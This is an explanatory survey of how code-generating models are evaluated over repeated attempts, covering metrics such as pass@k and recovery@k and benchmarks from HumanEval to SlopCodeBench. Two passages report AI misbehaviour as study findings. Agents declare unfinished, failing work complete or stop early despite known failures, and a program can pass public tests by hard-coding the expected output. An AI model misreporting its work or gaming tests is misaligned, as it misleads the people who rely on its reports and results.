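# Iterative agentic evaluation of code-generating models

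## From scoring one answer to scoring repeated attempts

Code-generating models are language models that write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. In most tests, the model receives a task and returns a program, and a grader checks whether the program does what the task required. This method, called static output scoring, grades a single output that the model could not test or revise.

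Iterative agentic evaluation lets the model do both. The model writes a program, the test environment runs it and returns an observation (such as an error message or an image of the result), and the model may change the program before the final score. An attempt is one complete program, submitted and run. A turn is one exchange in which the model acts and the environment responds, and an episode is all the turns spent on one task. Software developers also work in this kind of loop, so the test is closer to ordinary practice. But its results are harder to interpret, because the final score does not distinguish between causes of failure. The model may have planned badly, misjudged a position in space or failed to understand an error message, or the software around it may have ended the episode too early.

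### Grading a program by running it

For some time researchers graded generated code mainly by comparing its text with a reference solution. This is unreliable because very different programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. They graded programs by running them instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems. Each includes a function header, a short description and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which call the function on a known input and compare the result with the known answer. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The team wrote the problems by hand because public code on GitHub, a large part of the models' training data, already contained solutions to many published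 problems.

A language model samples its output, so the same prompt can yield a correct program once and a faulty one the next time. HumanEval's metric, pass@k, allows for this. It is the probability that at least one of k programs for a problem passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimated it by drawing n programs per problem (they used 200), counting the c programs that passed, and averaging over the problems:

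$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures. If 2 of 10 programs pass and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible picks contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed pass rate, gives estimates that are too low on average. For the same numbers, it gives 67%.

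Pass@k also served as an early stand-in for iteration. Real programming involves successive approaches and bug fixes, and Chen and colleagues approximated this by generating many programs and keeping one that passed. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each and 77.5% when it had 100 programs per problem and only one had to pass. This is resampling, because the model generates each new program without any information about the ones that failed. Success at resampling shows that the model can produce a correct program and that someone with the tests can identify it, but it isn't evidence that the model can read an error message and act on it.

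A high pass@k also doesn't imply consistency. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contrasts it with pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. A system that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Both metrics depend on the quality of the tests, and HumanEval's tests accept some incorrect programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of the benchmark with 80 times as many tests. Almost every pass@k score was lower on that version, by up to 28.9%.

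### One attempt in three dimensions

Static output scoring remains common, even for tasks where a single look at the result would reveal most mistakes. *VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) tests whether models can build three-dimensional objects by writing code. Each of its 220 tasks describes an object or a scene, and the model writes a Python program that assembles it from voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, in the Unreal game engine. The prompt contains the task, documentation for 47 functions and two or three short usage examples. Zheng and Bordes chose voxel software with no public source code so that models would have to learn the interface from the prompt.

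The tasks fall into three groups. Eighty "symbolic" tasks involve placing simple shapes at stated coordinates or reproducing patterns and letters. Fifty geometric construction tasks call for arches, spirals and shapes cut out of other shapes. The remaining 90 are artistic tasks, which call for subjects such as a medieval castle or an animal.

The platform checks the program's syntax, clears the scene, runs the code once with a 60-second limit, captures logs and error messages, and renders the result from the front, side and top and in perspective. Human annotators then use the four views to mark whether any object is visible and whether its position, material and shape are correct, and to rate its appearance from 0 to 10. Correct shape is the main measure. The model receives neither the logs nor the views, and it gets only one attempt.

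Zheng and Bordes tested eight models, all of them now superseded. Four of them show the pattern (figures in percent):

| Model | Any object visible | Correct shape, all tasks | Symbolic | Geometric | Artistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 90.3 | 52.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.1 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.1 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 23.7 | 19.2 |

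GPT-5 scored 87.9% overall but only 66.7% on geometric construction. The artistic tasks raise the average, probably because a prompt such as "create a cat" has many acceptable answers while a geometric prompt has few. The lower geometric score may not reflect spatial reasoning alone. Vocabulary may also matter, since only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built a correct frustum (a cone or pyramid with its top cut off), and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 built a correct prism. Chance may contribute too, since GPT-5 produced a correct crescent on one task but failed on a similar one. The paper reports no repeated runs of the same model on the same tasks under the same conditions. With 50 geometric tasks, a single task changes the category score by at least two percentage points.

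Gemini's 19.5% is even harder to interpret. About 80% of its outputs showed no object at all. When an object did appear, its shape was nearly always right. 20.1% of outputs showed an object and 19.5% had the right shape, a ratio of about 97%, close to GPT-5's 99%. The visible outputs may come from easier tasks, so the ratio does not establish that the two models have equal spatial skill. But almost all of the 68-point gap between them comes from whether anything appeared on the screen, which is different from whether a model can reason about shapes.

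It is unclear why the scenes were empty. Zheng and Bordes suspect trouble with the programming interface, and a figure caption attributes empty scenes to code that failed to run. But they report a 5.6% execution error rate for Gemini, which cannot account for the 80% of outputs without an object. Their breakdown lists 42 Gemini errors, or 19% of 220 tasks, so the 5.6% would have to be a share of about 750 submissions. The paper does not reconcile these figures. Much of the code may have run without errors but drawn nothing, for instance by defining a shape and never placing it in the scene.

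Zheng and Bordes also repeated the artistic tasks with five or more usage examples in the prompt. Gemini's score rose from 19.2% to 44.0%, which suggests that a lack of information about the interface had caused many of its failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.8% to 50.0%, GPT-5 Chat fell by 33.4 points, and GPT-5 barely changed. The gap between Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 66 points to 6, although the models themselves were the same. The score therefore mixes spatial skill with knowledge of the interface and how well the model handles a long prompt.

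Repeated attempts could separate some of these causes of failure. Models often invented plausible function names, such as MakeConeNode, that the interface does not contain. The error log identifies this mistake, so a model that had seen the log could correct it on the second attempt. A tower in the wrong place produces no error message, and the model would need one of the rendered views to notice it; some spatial benchmarks now return such observations. Recovery@k, the share of tasks failed on the first attempt that the model solves within k retries, would then distinguish a mistake in using the interface from a lasting inability to build the shape.

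### Agents and harnesses

A model that receives logs and views while it works is an agent in the usual technical sense. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a language model that repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. The model only produces text, so other software has to run the commands in that text, pass the results back, control how much of the history is kept, and stop the episode when time or money runs out. This software is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It includes the prompt, tools, memory handling, limits and retry rules. The number of usage examples in VoxelCodeBench's prompt is therefore a harness setting, although the model there has only one attempt.

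Anthropic separates this agent harness from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records every step and grades the results. Testing an agent always means testing the model and its harness together. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome still depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

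Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* that pass@k ignores the compute used to produce each solution. When a model makes three attempts within an episode, the episode counts as one sample even though the model wrote three programs. Comparing episodes with single answers at the same k therefore favours the episodes.

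### From single functions to repositories and terminals

Two years after HumanEval set the pattern for static benchmarks, *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) provided a standard test built around execution feedback. It placed existing tasks for the Linux shell, the database language SQL and Python inside isolated containers, where the model's commands ran and their output came back as the next observation. With up to ten turns, GPT-4 rose from 9.1% to 73.7% on the SQL tasks and from 34.0% to 48.5% on the shell tasks. Part of the gain came from stopping the loop as soon as the grader found a correct answer, so the model never had to judge that it was finished. In SQL, part also came from the many turns the model used to explore the database before it could write the right query. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) varied the turn limit from one to five on 586 problems from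 eight older datasets. Models could run Python, and in one condition GPT-4 played a user who offered advice. Each additional turn with tools added 1 to 8 points, and the advice added 2 to 17. Claude-2 led the smaller claude-instant-1 by 26.4% to 12.1% with one turn but trailed it by 39.9% to 45.9% with five, so the ranking on single answers did not carry over to interaction. However, the choice of problems favoured interaction, because Wang and colleagues had removed those that GPT-3.5 finished within two turns.

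Benchmarks meanwhile moved from short functions to whole repositories. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects and graded solutions with the projects' own tests. In its first baselines, models received retrieved files and wrote one patch without interaction. The best, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A year later, the SWE-agent team tested GPT-4 Turbo on a 300-task subset. It resolved 2.67% with a single patch, 11.0% as an agent with a plain shell, and 18.0% as an agent with commands designed for language models. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection, had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting these scores because 59.4% of the 138 hard problems it audited had flawed tests or descriptions,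 and because every frontier model it examined could reproduce some fixes or problem texts from memory. Terminal tasks also became larger. *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces this growth from NL2Bash, which in 2018 tested the translation of a sentence into a shell command, through InterCode to Terminal-Bench, where agents complete whole jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source.

### Feedback on a fixed task, or a task that grows

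The label "multi-turn" covers two different kinds of test. InterCode and MINT use feedback turns, in which the task stays fixed and each turn gives the model information that may help with it. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *ConvCodeWorld*, where each new program depends on the unchanged problem description, the previous program and the feedback on that program.

Other benchmarks simulate a user who reveals or adds requirements during the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn, on six tasks that included writing Python functions and SQL queries. Average performance fell from about 90% when models received the whole instruction at the start to 65% when they received it in pieces. As a control, Laban and Hayashi gave models all the pieces in a single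 message to separate the effect of gradual disclosure from the effect of rewording. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it.

The same effect appears in larger projects. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two versions of 75 repository tasks, graded with the same tests and rubrics. In one version, agents received all the requirements at once. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request and added details after inspecting the work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.7% on the first version and 26.7% on the second, and GPT 5.5 scored 48.0% and 24.7%. The simulator caused some of the loss, because about 12% of the failure labels concerned requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. The paper's term for the first version, "single-turn", can also mislead. It means that the user sends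 one message, but Opus 4.8 still took an average of 56 steps, so this baseline is already an iterative agentic evaluation.

When requirements accumulate, a model can also fail by breaking something that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) uses the same fixed sequence of eight requests for 542 tasks and tests whether the latest code still meets the earlier requirements. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) keeps one workspace, so each round starts with the files from the previous round. The model receives the next instruction only after its code passes the tests for all requirements still in force, and the benchmark records the round in which the code first fails.

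*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) combined feedback turns with turns that add requirements in one small experiment. The coding agent Aider received unit test results and could retry up to three times. A single retry lifted most models above 90% correct and secure code when the whole task came at once. Retries also helped when the task expanded over several turns, but models stayed below their own single-turn scores. Feedback therefore raises scores while growing requirements lower them, and an average over both would hide how well a model corrects itself.

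## How the loop runs and how it is scored

### The loop as an algorithm

When the task stays fixed, most iterative evaluations follow the same short algorithm. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, state it for small Python problems. With a limit of T turns, it runs as follows:

1. The environment gives the model an instruction, x.
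2. At turn t, the model writes a complete program, y_t.
3. The environment runs the program on a set of public tests and returns an observation, o_t, such as the failed tests or an error message.
4. If the program passes every public test, or if t has reached T, the loop stops. Otherwise the program and the observation join the history, and the model writes a revision.
5. A grader runs the last program on private tests, which the model has never seen. The score is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it does not.

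The program is the model's action. The history contains everything the model can draw on when it acts:

$$s_t = (x, y_1, o_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

At the first turn, the history contains only the instruction, so the first attempt is what static output scoring would grade. Some loops keep less than the full history. In the test loop of *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training models on execution feedback, the history includes only the previous program and the feedback on it. This keeps prompts short, but a model could repeat a mistake from two attempts earlier because the prompt no longer includes that attempt or its feedback.

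Private tests are needed because public tests stop being good evidence once a model has worked against them. Feedback on a failed test often includes the expected output, so a program can pass by returning that output for that one input. The public tests may also be too few to catch a bug. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a run on one of its 69 long software projects in which Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout engine. The engine passed every public test but gave floating elements the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 private ones. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses a simpler loop of up to five attempts, in which the same tests produce the error messages and decide the score, so a success there is weaker evidence that the program is correct.

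A model can also fail the private tests for reasons that debugging skill can't fix. If a wrong program passes the public tests, the loop stops and the model gets no feedback about the mistake. Zheng and colleagues also run only the last program of an episode on the private tests, so a correct program from an earlier turn doesn't count if the model has since replaced it.

### What carries over, and when the episode ends

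The loops for small problems use reset-and-retry, in which each attempt starts from the original state of the task. The environment runs the new program from scratch, and the failed program remains only as text in the history. With persistent state, each turn starts from the files, databases or other state that the previous turn left. In *Multi-step SWE*, for example, each project is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, and the agent starts each request in the workspace it left after the previous one.

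Conversation history and files can persist independently of each other. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend a program in several stages. It keeps the files between stages but clears the conversation, so the agent has to work out from its own code what it did earlier. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents streams of related office and research tasks and allows several attempts at each, with state shared between attempts. A half-finished file from the first attempt may help or hinder the second, in which case the result of the retry reflects more than the agent's use of the feedback.

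Attempts are easy to count in a loop with fixed refinement rounds. In open-ended tool use, the agent chooses what to do at each turn and may only list a folder's contents, so counting retries requires a rule. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks composed from smaller skills, counts a retry only when the agent makes another attempt that leads to a check of the goal. It does not count reading files, unrelated work or edits without verification.

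Open-ended loops usually let the agent decide when to stop, and agents often decide badly. Zeng and colleagues allowed two to four hours per request, but only 12% of the failed requests ran to within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failures, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent's report was a poor guide to whether the work was correct: when it reported completion without naming a shortcoming, the work still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. A loop that stops automatically at the first correct answer, as InterCode's did, keeps the agent's poor stopping decisions from affecting the score.

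The type of limit also affects scores. Under a turn limit, a one-line fix counts the same as a complete rewrite. How much a model can do within a time limit depends partly on how fast the provider serves it, and a token limit penalises models that reason at length. Orlanski and colleagues set a two-hour limit on each run, with no cap on turns or spending. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) used 35 of the same 36 problems with a limit of one million tokens per stage, so scores from the two studies are not interchangeable.

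When the number of generated programs is fixed, allowing more turns does not always improve results. In one experiment on competition problems with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, Zheng and colleagues allowed 100 generated programs per problem, 10 of which could be submitted to the private tests. Episodes of at most three turns gave the best results. Longer episodes used up programs that would have helped more as new attempts.

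### Is a correct program always one step away?

Jain and colleagues base their training method on the claim that code generation is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a correct program can always be written in the next turn, however bad the earlier attempts were. They reason that correctness depends only on the program and the problem, so the best next program is the same after ten failures as it was at the start.

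The formal version uses the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here V* is the reward that a perfect policy expects from history s, and Q* is the reward it expects if it first takes action a and then acts perfectly. The advantage, Q* − V*, shows how much one bad action lowers the expected reward. Jain and colleagues call a task one-step recoverable if the advantage is at most 1 for every history and action. Taken literally, this condition excludes nothing, because the advantage of a perfect policy is never positive. A lower bound of −1 would not help much either, because with a single final score of 0 or 1, even an action that destroys all chance of success lowers the expected reward by at most 1. The substantive part of the claim is the argument that a perfect policy can still solve the problem after a wrong program, as long as one turn remains.

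If that holds, training can reward each program for its own correctness, without working out which earlier turn to credit. Jain and colleagues derive a bound, proportional to T, on the gap between the trained model and an ideal one. For tasks without recovery, the worst-case gap grows with T².

A model may fail to recover from a mistake even when the task allows it. In experiments on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, Llama 3.1 8B solved 52.1% of the problems with one turn and 58.9% with up to three. It never solved the other 41%, although it could have submitted a correct program at any turn. The history also matters more to an imperfect model than to a perfect one. Because a failed program may expose the edge case that makes the next attempt succeed, the training method in *MURPHY* gives credit to failures that led to a later fix.

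The argument breaks down when the score depends on more than the last program. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database cannot bring it back by writing better code. Robots often face this problem, since a failed grasp can push an object out of reach. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) analysed GPT-6 Astra controlling robots on 12 manipulation benchmarks, with the same model critiquing each action. Episodes without a failed action succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for episodes with one or two. Harder tasks probably produce both more failed actions and fewer successes, so this gap does not measure how much a failed action reduces the chance of success. The agent eventually repaired 57.7% of the failed actions that the team analysed.

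Software workspaces are an intermediate case. An agent can usually rewrite any file, so few mistakes are final, but repairs may take a lot of work. One project in *Multi-step SWE* is a PHP interpreter, and the reference solution to its first request has about 37,000 lines. Agents passed 70.2% of the requests that followed a passed request and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Part of this difference must come from difficulty, since an agent that fails one request in a hard project is likely to fail others in it. Most requests also re-test earlier behaviour, so an old fault alone can make a new request fail. To separate these effects, each request would have to start from a correct reference solution, a control that Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

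### First-attempt success, recovery and damage

A model's final score depends on how many tasks it solves on the first attempt and how many it gains or loses by revising. First-attempt success, p, is the share of tasks that the first program solves. Recovery, r, is the share of first-attempt failures that end in success. Damage, d, is the share of first-attempt successes that end in failure because the model broke working code. The same success criterion must apply to the first and final programs.

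Out of N tasks, pN start correct, and a share 1 − d of these stay correct. The remaining (1 − p)N start wrong, and a share r of these end correct. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

$$\text{final success} = p(1-d) + (1-p)r$$

This accounting identity holds exactly for any set of tasks with both outcomes recorded. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, calling 1 − d a model's "confidence" score and r its "critique" score. Reitich (2026) arrived at the same identity in *Correction and Corruption* and called the two rates correction and corruption.

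Revision raises the score only if (1 − p)r is larger than pd. This becomes harder to achieve as first attempts improve. With p at 75%, recovery has to be more than 3 times the damage rate, and with p at 95% it has to be more than 19 times. In tests on school mathematics problems, where models reviewed their own answers without any outside feedback, Yang and colleagues found the following (in percent):

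| Model | First attempt (p) | Damage (d) | Recovery (r) | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 92.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo made a smaller share of its correct answers wrong than Llama did, but it still ended with fewer correct answers than it started with because it had so few wrong ones to fix. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) gives a more extreme case from robotics, in which the control model succeeded 124 times for every failure on one set of tasks. A recovery method that turned 1% of those successes into failures would lose more than it could gain by fixing every failure.

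In many coding loops, d, the rate at which revision breaks correct answers, is zero because the loop stops once the program passes. Reitich illustrates the effect with published GPT-4 results on 200 mathematics problems. When the model reviewed all its answers, the number correct fell from 191 to 183. These totals leave the correction and corruption rates uncertain, since anything from 0 corrections and 8 corruptions to 9 corrections and 17 corruptions would produce the same loss. When the procedure left answers known to be correct unchanged, the number correct rose from 191 to 195. No correct answer could be corrupted in that version, so the gain must consist of exactly four corrections.

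Revision can still break correct programs when the signal to revise is unreliable. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem on which the first solution passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed tests generated by a model. Such a false alarm prompts an unnecessary revision, which may not preserve the correct behaviour. Extra material in the prompt can also do harm. Reitich asked small open models to revise 357 MBPP programs that already passed their tests, and the revisions broke 28 of them (8%). When the prompt also included a helper artifact from another model, the revisions broke 100 (28%), with the same programs, revising model and tests.

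### Two models with the same final score

Suppose that d is zero and that two models attempt 100 tasks. Model A has p = 60% and r = 25%. It solves 60 tasks at once and recovers 10 of the other 40. Model B has p = 40% and r = 50%. It solves 40 at once and recovers 30 of the other 60:

$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.70 \qquad\qquad 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.70$$

Both models finish at 70%, but Model A is the better choice if nobody can run the code before using it. Model B depends on feedback for 30 of its 70 successes, so it would lose more if the feedback became less informative. The tie would also break if revision damaged just 5% of the initially correct programs, leaving A at 67% and B at 68%.

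The two recovery rates cover different failures, so they do not show that B is twice as good at correcting itself. Suppose that B failed on the same 40 tasks as A and on 20 easier ones that A solved on the first attempt. B could have recovered all 20 of the easier tasks and 10 of the 40 shared ones. Its recovery rate on the shared failures would then be 25%, the same as A's.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports a pattern of this kind on 500 mathematics problems. DeepSeek, the most accurate of three older models, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of its 168 (26.8%). Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, and 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The evidence is weak because the models labelled their own errors and the confidence intervals for the two recovery rates overlap.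 But it shows why a lower recovery rate need not mean a weaker ability to correct errors.

The same selection can affect a single model over several rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the identity repeatedly, with r and d measured per round and assumed constant. Success then approaches a ceiling of r/(r + d). With d at 5%, the ceiling would be 83% for a model that recovers a quarter of its failures each round and 91% for one that recovers half. With d at zero, it would be 100%, which is implausible if the model fixes the easy failures first and is left with the hard ones. In Li's data, DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round of repeated correction and gained almost nothing afterwards. At a constant 20% per round, it would have corrected 49% of its errors after three rounds.

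A fair comparison therefore needs a common set of failures. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-control tasks, uses such a set to compare three methods with the same model. After DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed 157 browser tasks on the first trial, plain retries without memory, which serve as a resampling baseline, solved 76 of them. Reflexion, in which the agent writes down lessons from its failure, solved 86, and a third method called VEX² solved 118. To compare two different models, an evaluator could use only the tasks that both failed, or give both models the same faulty programs to repair. The first option discards data, and the second tests how well a model repairs code that it may not have written.

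The definition of recovery@k must also specify how to count tasks that the agent abandons. *SkillHorizon* fixes the set of eligible goals at the first failure and uses the same set for every k, including goals that the agent never checks again. If abandoned goals were excluded, an agent that gave up on everything difficult would appear to recover well. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) reports first-round success, success after two rounds and conditional recovery together, using 26 C++ tasks with four trials each. Reporting all three helps to distinguish a model that succeeds more reliably in the first round from one that makes better use of feedback.

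### Partial progress and cost

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how much of a task the agent completed in an episode that lasts many hours. A progress rate gives partial credit, usually as the share of a task's stages or subgoals that the agent has completed. The agent benchmark AgentBoard uses the term this way. In *Multi-step SWE*, the closest equivalent is the share of requests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual requests but completed only 18.5% of its runs without a failed request. Across all nine models, the share of runs with no failure so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a project to 9.0% in the last. The share of individual requests passed fell less, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

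Agents can satisfy some later requests after failing an earlier one, which an all-or-nothing score doesn't show. But a progress rate depends on how the benchmark's designers divided the task. If they split an easy part into five stages and leave a hard part as one, an agent that completes only the easy part scores higher than it would if each part were one stage.

Tokens per solved task, a measure of efficiency, is the number of tokens used on all tasks, including the failed ones, divided by the number solved. In the two-model example, suppose that each attempt uses 10,000 tokens and that each model gets one retry after a failure. Model A makes 140 attempts and model B makes 160. A therefore uses 20,000 tokens per solved task and B uses about 22,900, although their final scores are equal.

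Models can rank differently on token use than on cost. On SlopCodeBench, where each problem consists of several checkpoints, Orlanski and colleagues report that Composer 2 used 0.38 billion tokens in total and Kimi K2.6 used 1.14 billion. Composer 2 solved 12 of the 196 checkpoints under the strictest criterion, and Kimi K2.6 solved 21. Composer 2 therefore used about 32 million tokens per solved checkpoint, and Kimi K2.6 used about 54 million. Based on the average cost per checkpoint, however, both models cost about $7 per solved checkpoint.

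### SlopCodeBench and the cost of early decisions

SlopCodeBench (March 2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own code. It has 36 problems with 3 to 8 checkpoints each. The agent starts with an empty workspace, and at each later checkpoint it receives a new specification and the files it left behind. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

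The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal design. It never sees the test suite or any results from it. At each checkpoint, the tests cover core functions, error handling and less obvious cases, and include all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The strict score requires the program to pass every test. The isolated score leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core score counts only the tests of the current checkpoint's core functions.

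Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models in command-line harnesses, mostly those of the models' own providers. No model solved a complete problem. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict score, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. The core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost per checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its initial level. The core tests exclude old requirements, so repeated failures on old tests cannot explain this drop by themselves. Later checkpoints may be harder. Like *Multi-step SWE*, the study has no control in which agents start each stage from a sound reference solution.

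The study also measured how the code changed. Its main measure, structural erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. Each function f receives a weight based on its complexity and its number of source lines (SLOC):

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, so it is high when a few complex functions contain most of the program's logic. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints and made it seven times as complex.

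The team also measured 473 Python repositories written by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human code and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human code and 0.44 in the agents'. Human code also deteriorated, but less often, with erosion rising in 53% of the repositories. Comparing growth rates is less reliable than comparing levels, because a commit to an established project is often a much smaller change than a checkpoint.

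Newer models have improved only slightly on the strict score. The table combines results from the study with later ones from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard:

| Model | Strict (%) | Isolated (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | $3.17 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
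| GPT 5.6 Sol | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| GPT 6 Astra, very high effort | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | $3.87 |

GPT 6 Astra's lead over GPT 5.5 is 3 of the 196 checkpoints, which could be noise between runs. Its code was about half as verbose as GPT 5.5's (0.16 against 0.32) but somewhat more eroded. Core scores have risen more clearly, so newer models do better on the central functions of each stage but still fail some of the other tests.

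Instructions to write cleaner code only partly helped. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan. With the first prompt, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Under both prompts, code usually started cleaner but then deteriorated at much the same rate as without them.

Chapados and colleagues tested whether feedback during the work would do better. After each turn that changed the code, the harness listed the modified functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the feedback removed nearly all the erosion that remained with the general instructions alone. For GPT-6 Luna, erosion fell from 0.70 to almost zero.

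Much of that improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. When the team merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, just 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. Total branching in those models' code still fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real. Correctness did not measurably improve. When the agents also received feedback on test coverage, the pooled pass rate on hidden tests changed by −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and one of the team's statistical models indicated a small loss. Chapados and colleagues expect cleaner code to help in larger projects with longer sequences of changes, but no benchmark they used was long enough to test this. On SlopCodeBench, code quality and scores decline together, but the team found no sign that the first decline causes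 the second within eight checkpoints.

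## What different kinds of feedback do to success

Whether a model recovers from a failed attempt depends partly on what the feedback contains. Feedback may show where the fault is, suggest a repair, do both, or do neither. Some mistakes produce no error message.

### What each channel can reveal

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robot control. Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model from 2024, had to write a program that makes a robot arm put a red cube on a green one. Its program looked up the positions of both cubes, calculated a point 5 cm above the green cube, moved the gripper there and opened it, but never picked up the red cube. Every line is valid code, so the program can run to the end without an error even though it doesn't stack the cubes.

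The table lists the main feedback channels and what each could contribute in this case:

| Feedback | What it can reveal | For the cube program |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler errors | Invalid syntax and mismatched types, before the program runs | Nothing |
| Runtime trace | The line where a running program crashed, and the reason | Nothing |
| Test results | Wrong results, in the cases that the tests cover | The red cube is not on the green cube |
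| Printed state | Any value that the program measures and prints | The red cube's height, if the program prints it |
| Raw image | Anything visible to the camera | The red cube is still on the table |
| Text description of an image | Whatever the describing model notices | The red cube has not moved |
| Verbal critique | The fault and a possible repair, if the critic is right | The program must grasp the red cube first |

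Printed state helps only if the program prints the right value. In this example the gripper ends up exactly where it should be, so printing its position would wrongly suggest success. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, likewise found that failed attempts can reach the right intermediate positions.

Printing the right value can expose a fault that no trace would show. In another run that Fu and colleagues describe, an agent had to rearrange a stack of cubes, and its first program apparently finished without crashing. But the printed output showed the grasp point for the red cube about 10 cm from the robot's base, while the cube itself was about 70 cm away. The agent noticed the mismatch, and its next program rejected any grasp point within 20 cm of the base and used the cube's measured position instead.

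### Nine combinations of feedback

ConvCodeWorld, a 2025 benchmark by Han and colleagues, uses ordinary Python problems and keeps the task fixed while varying the feedback. Compiler messages are always present. Test results can be absent, cover part of the program or cover all of it, and verbal critique can be absent, novice-level or expert-level, which gives nine combinations.

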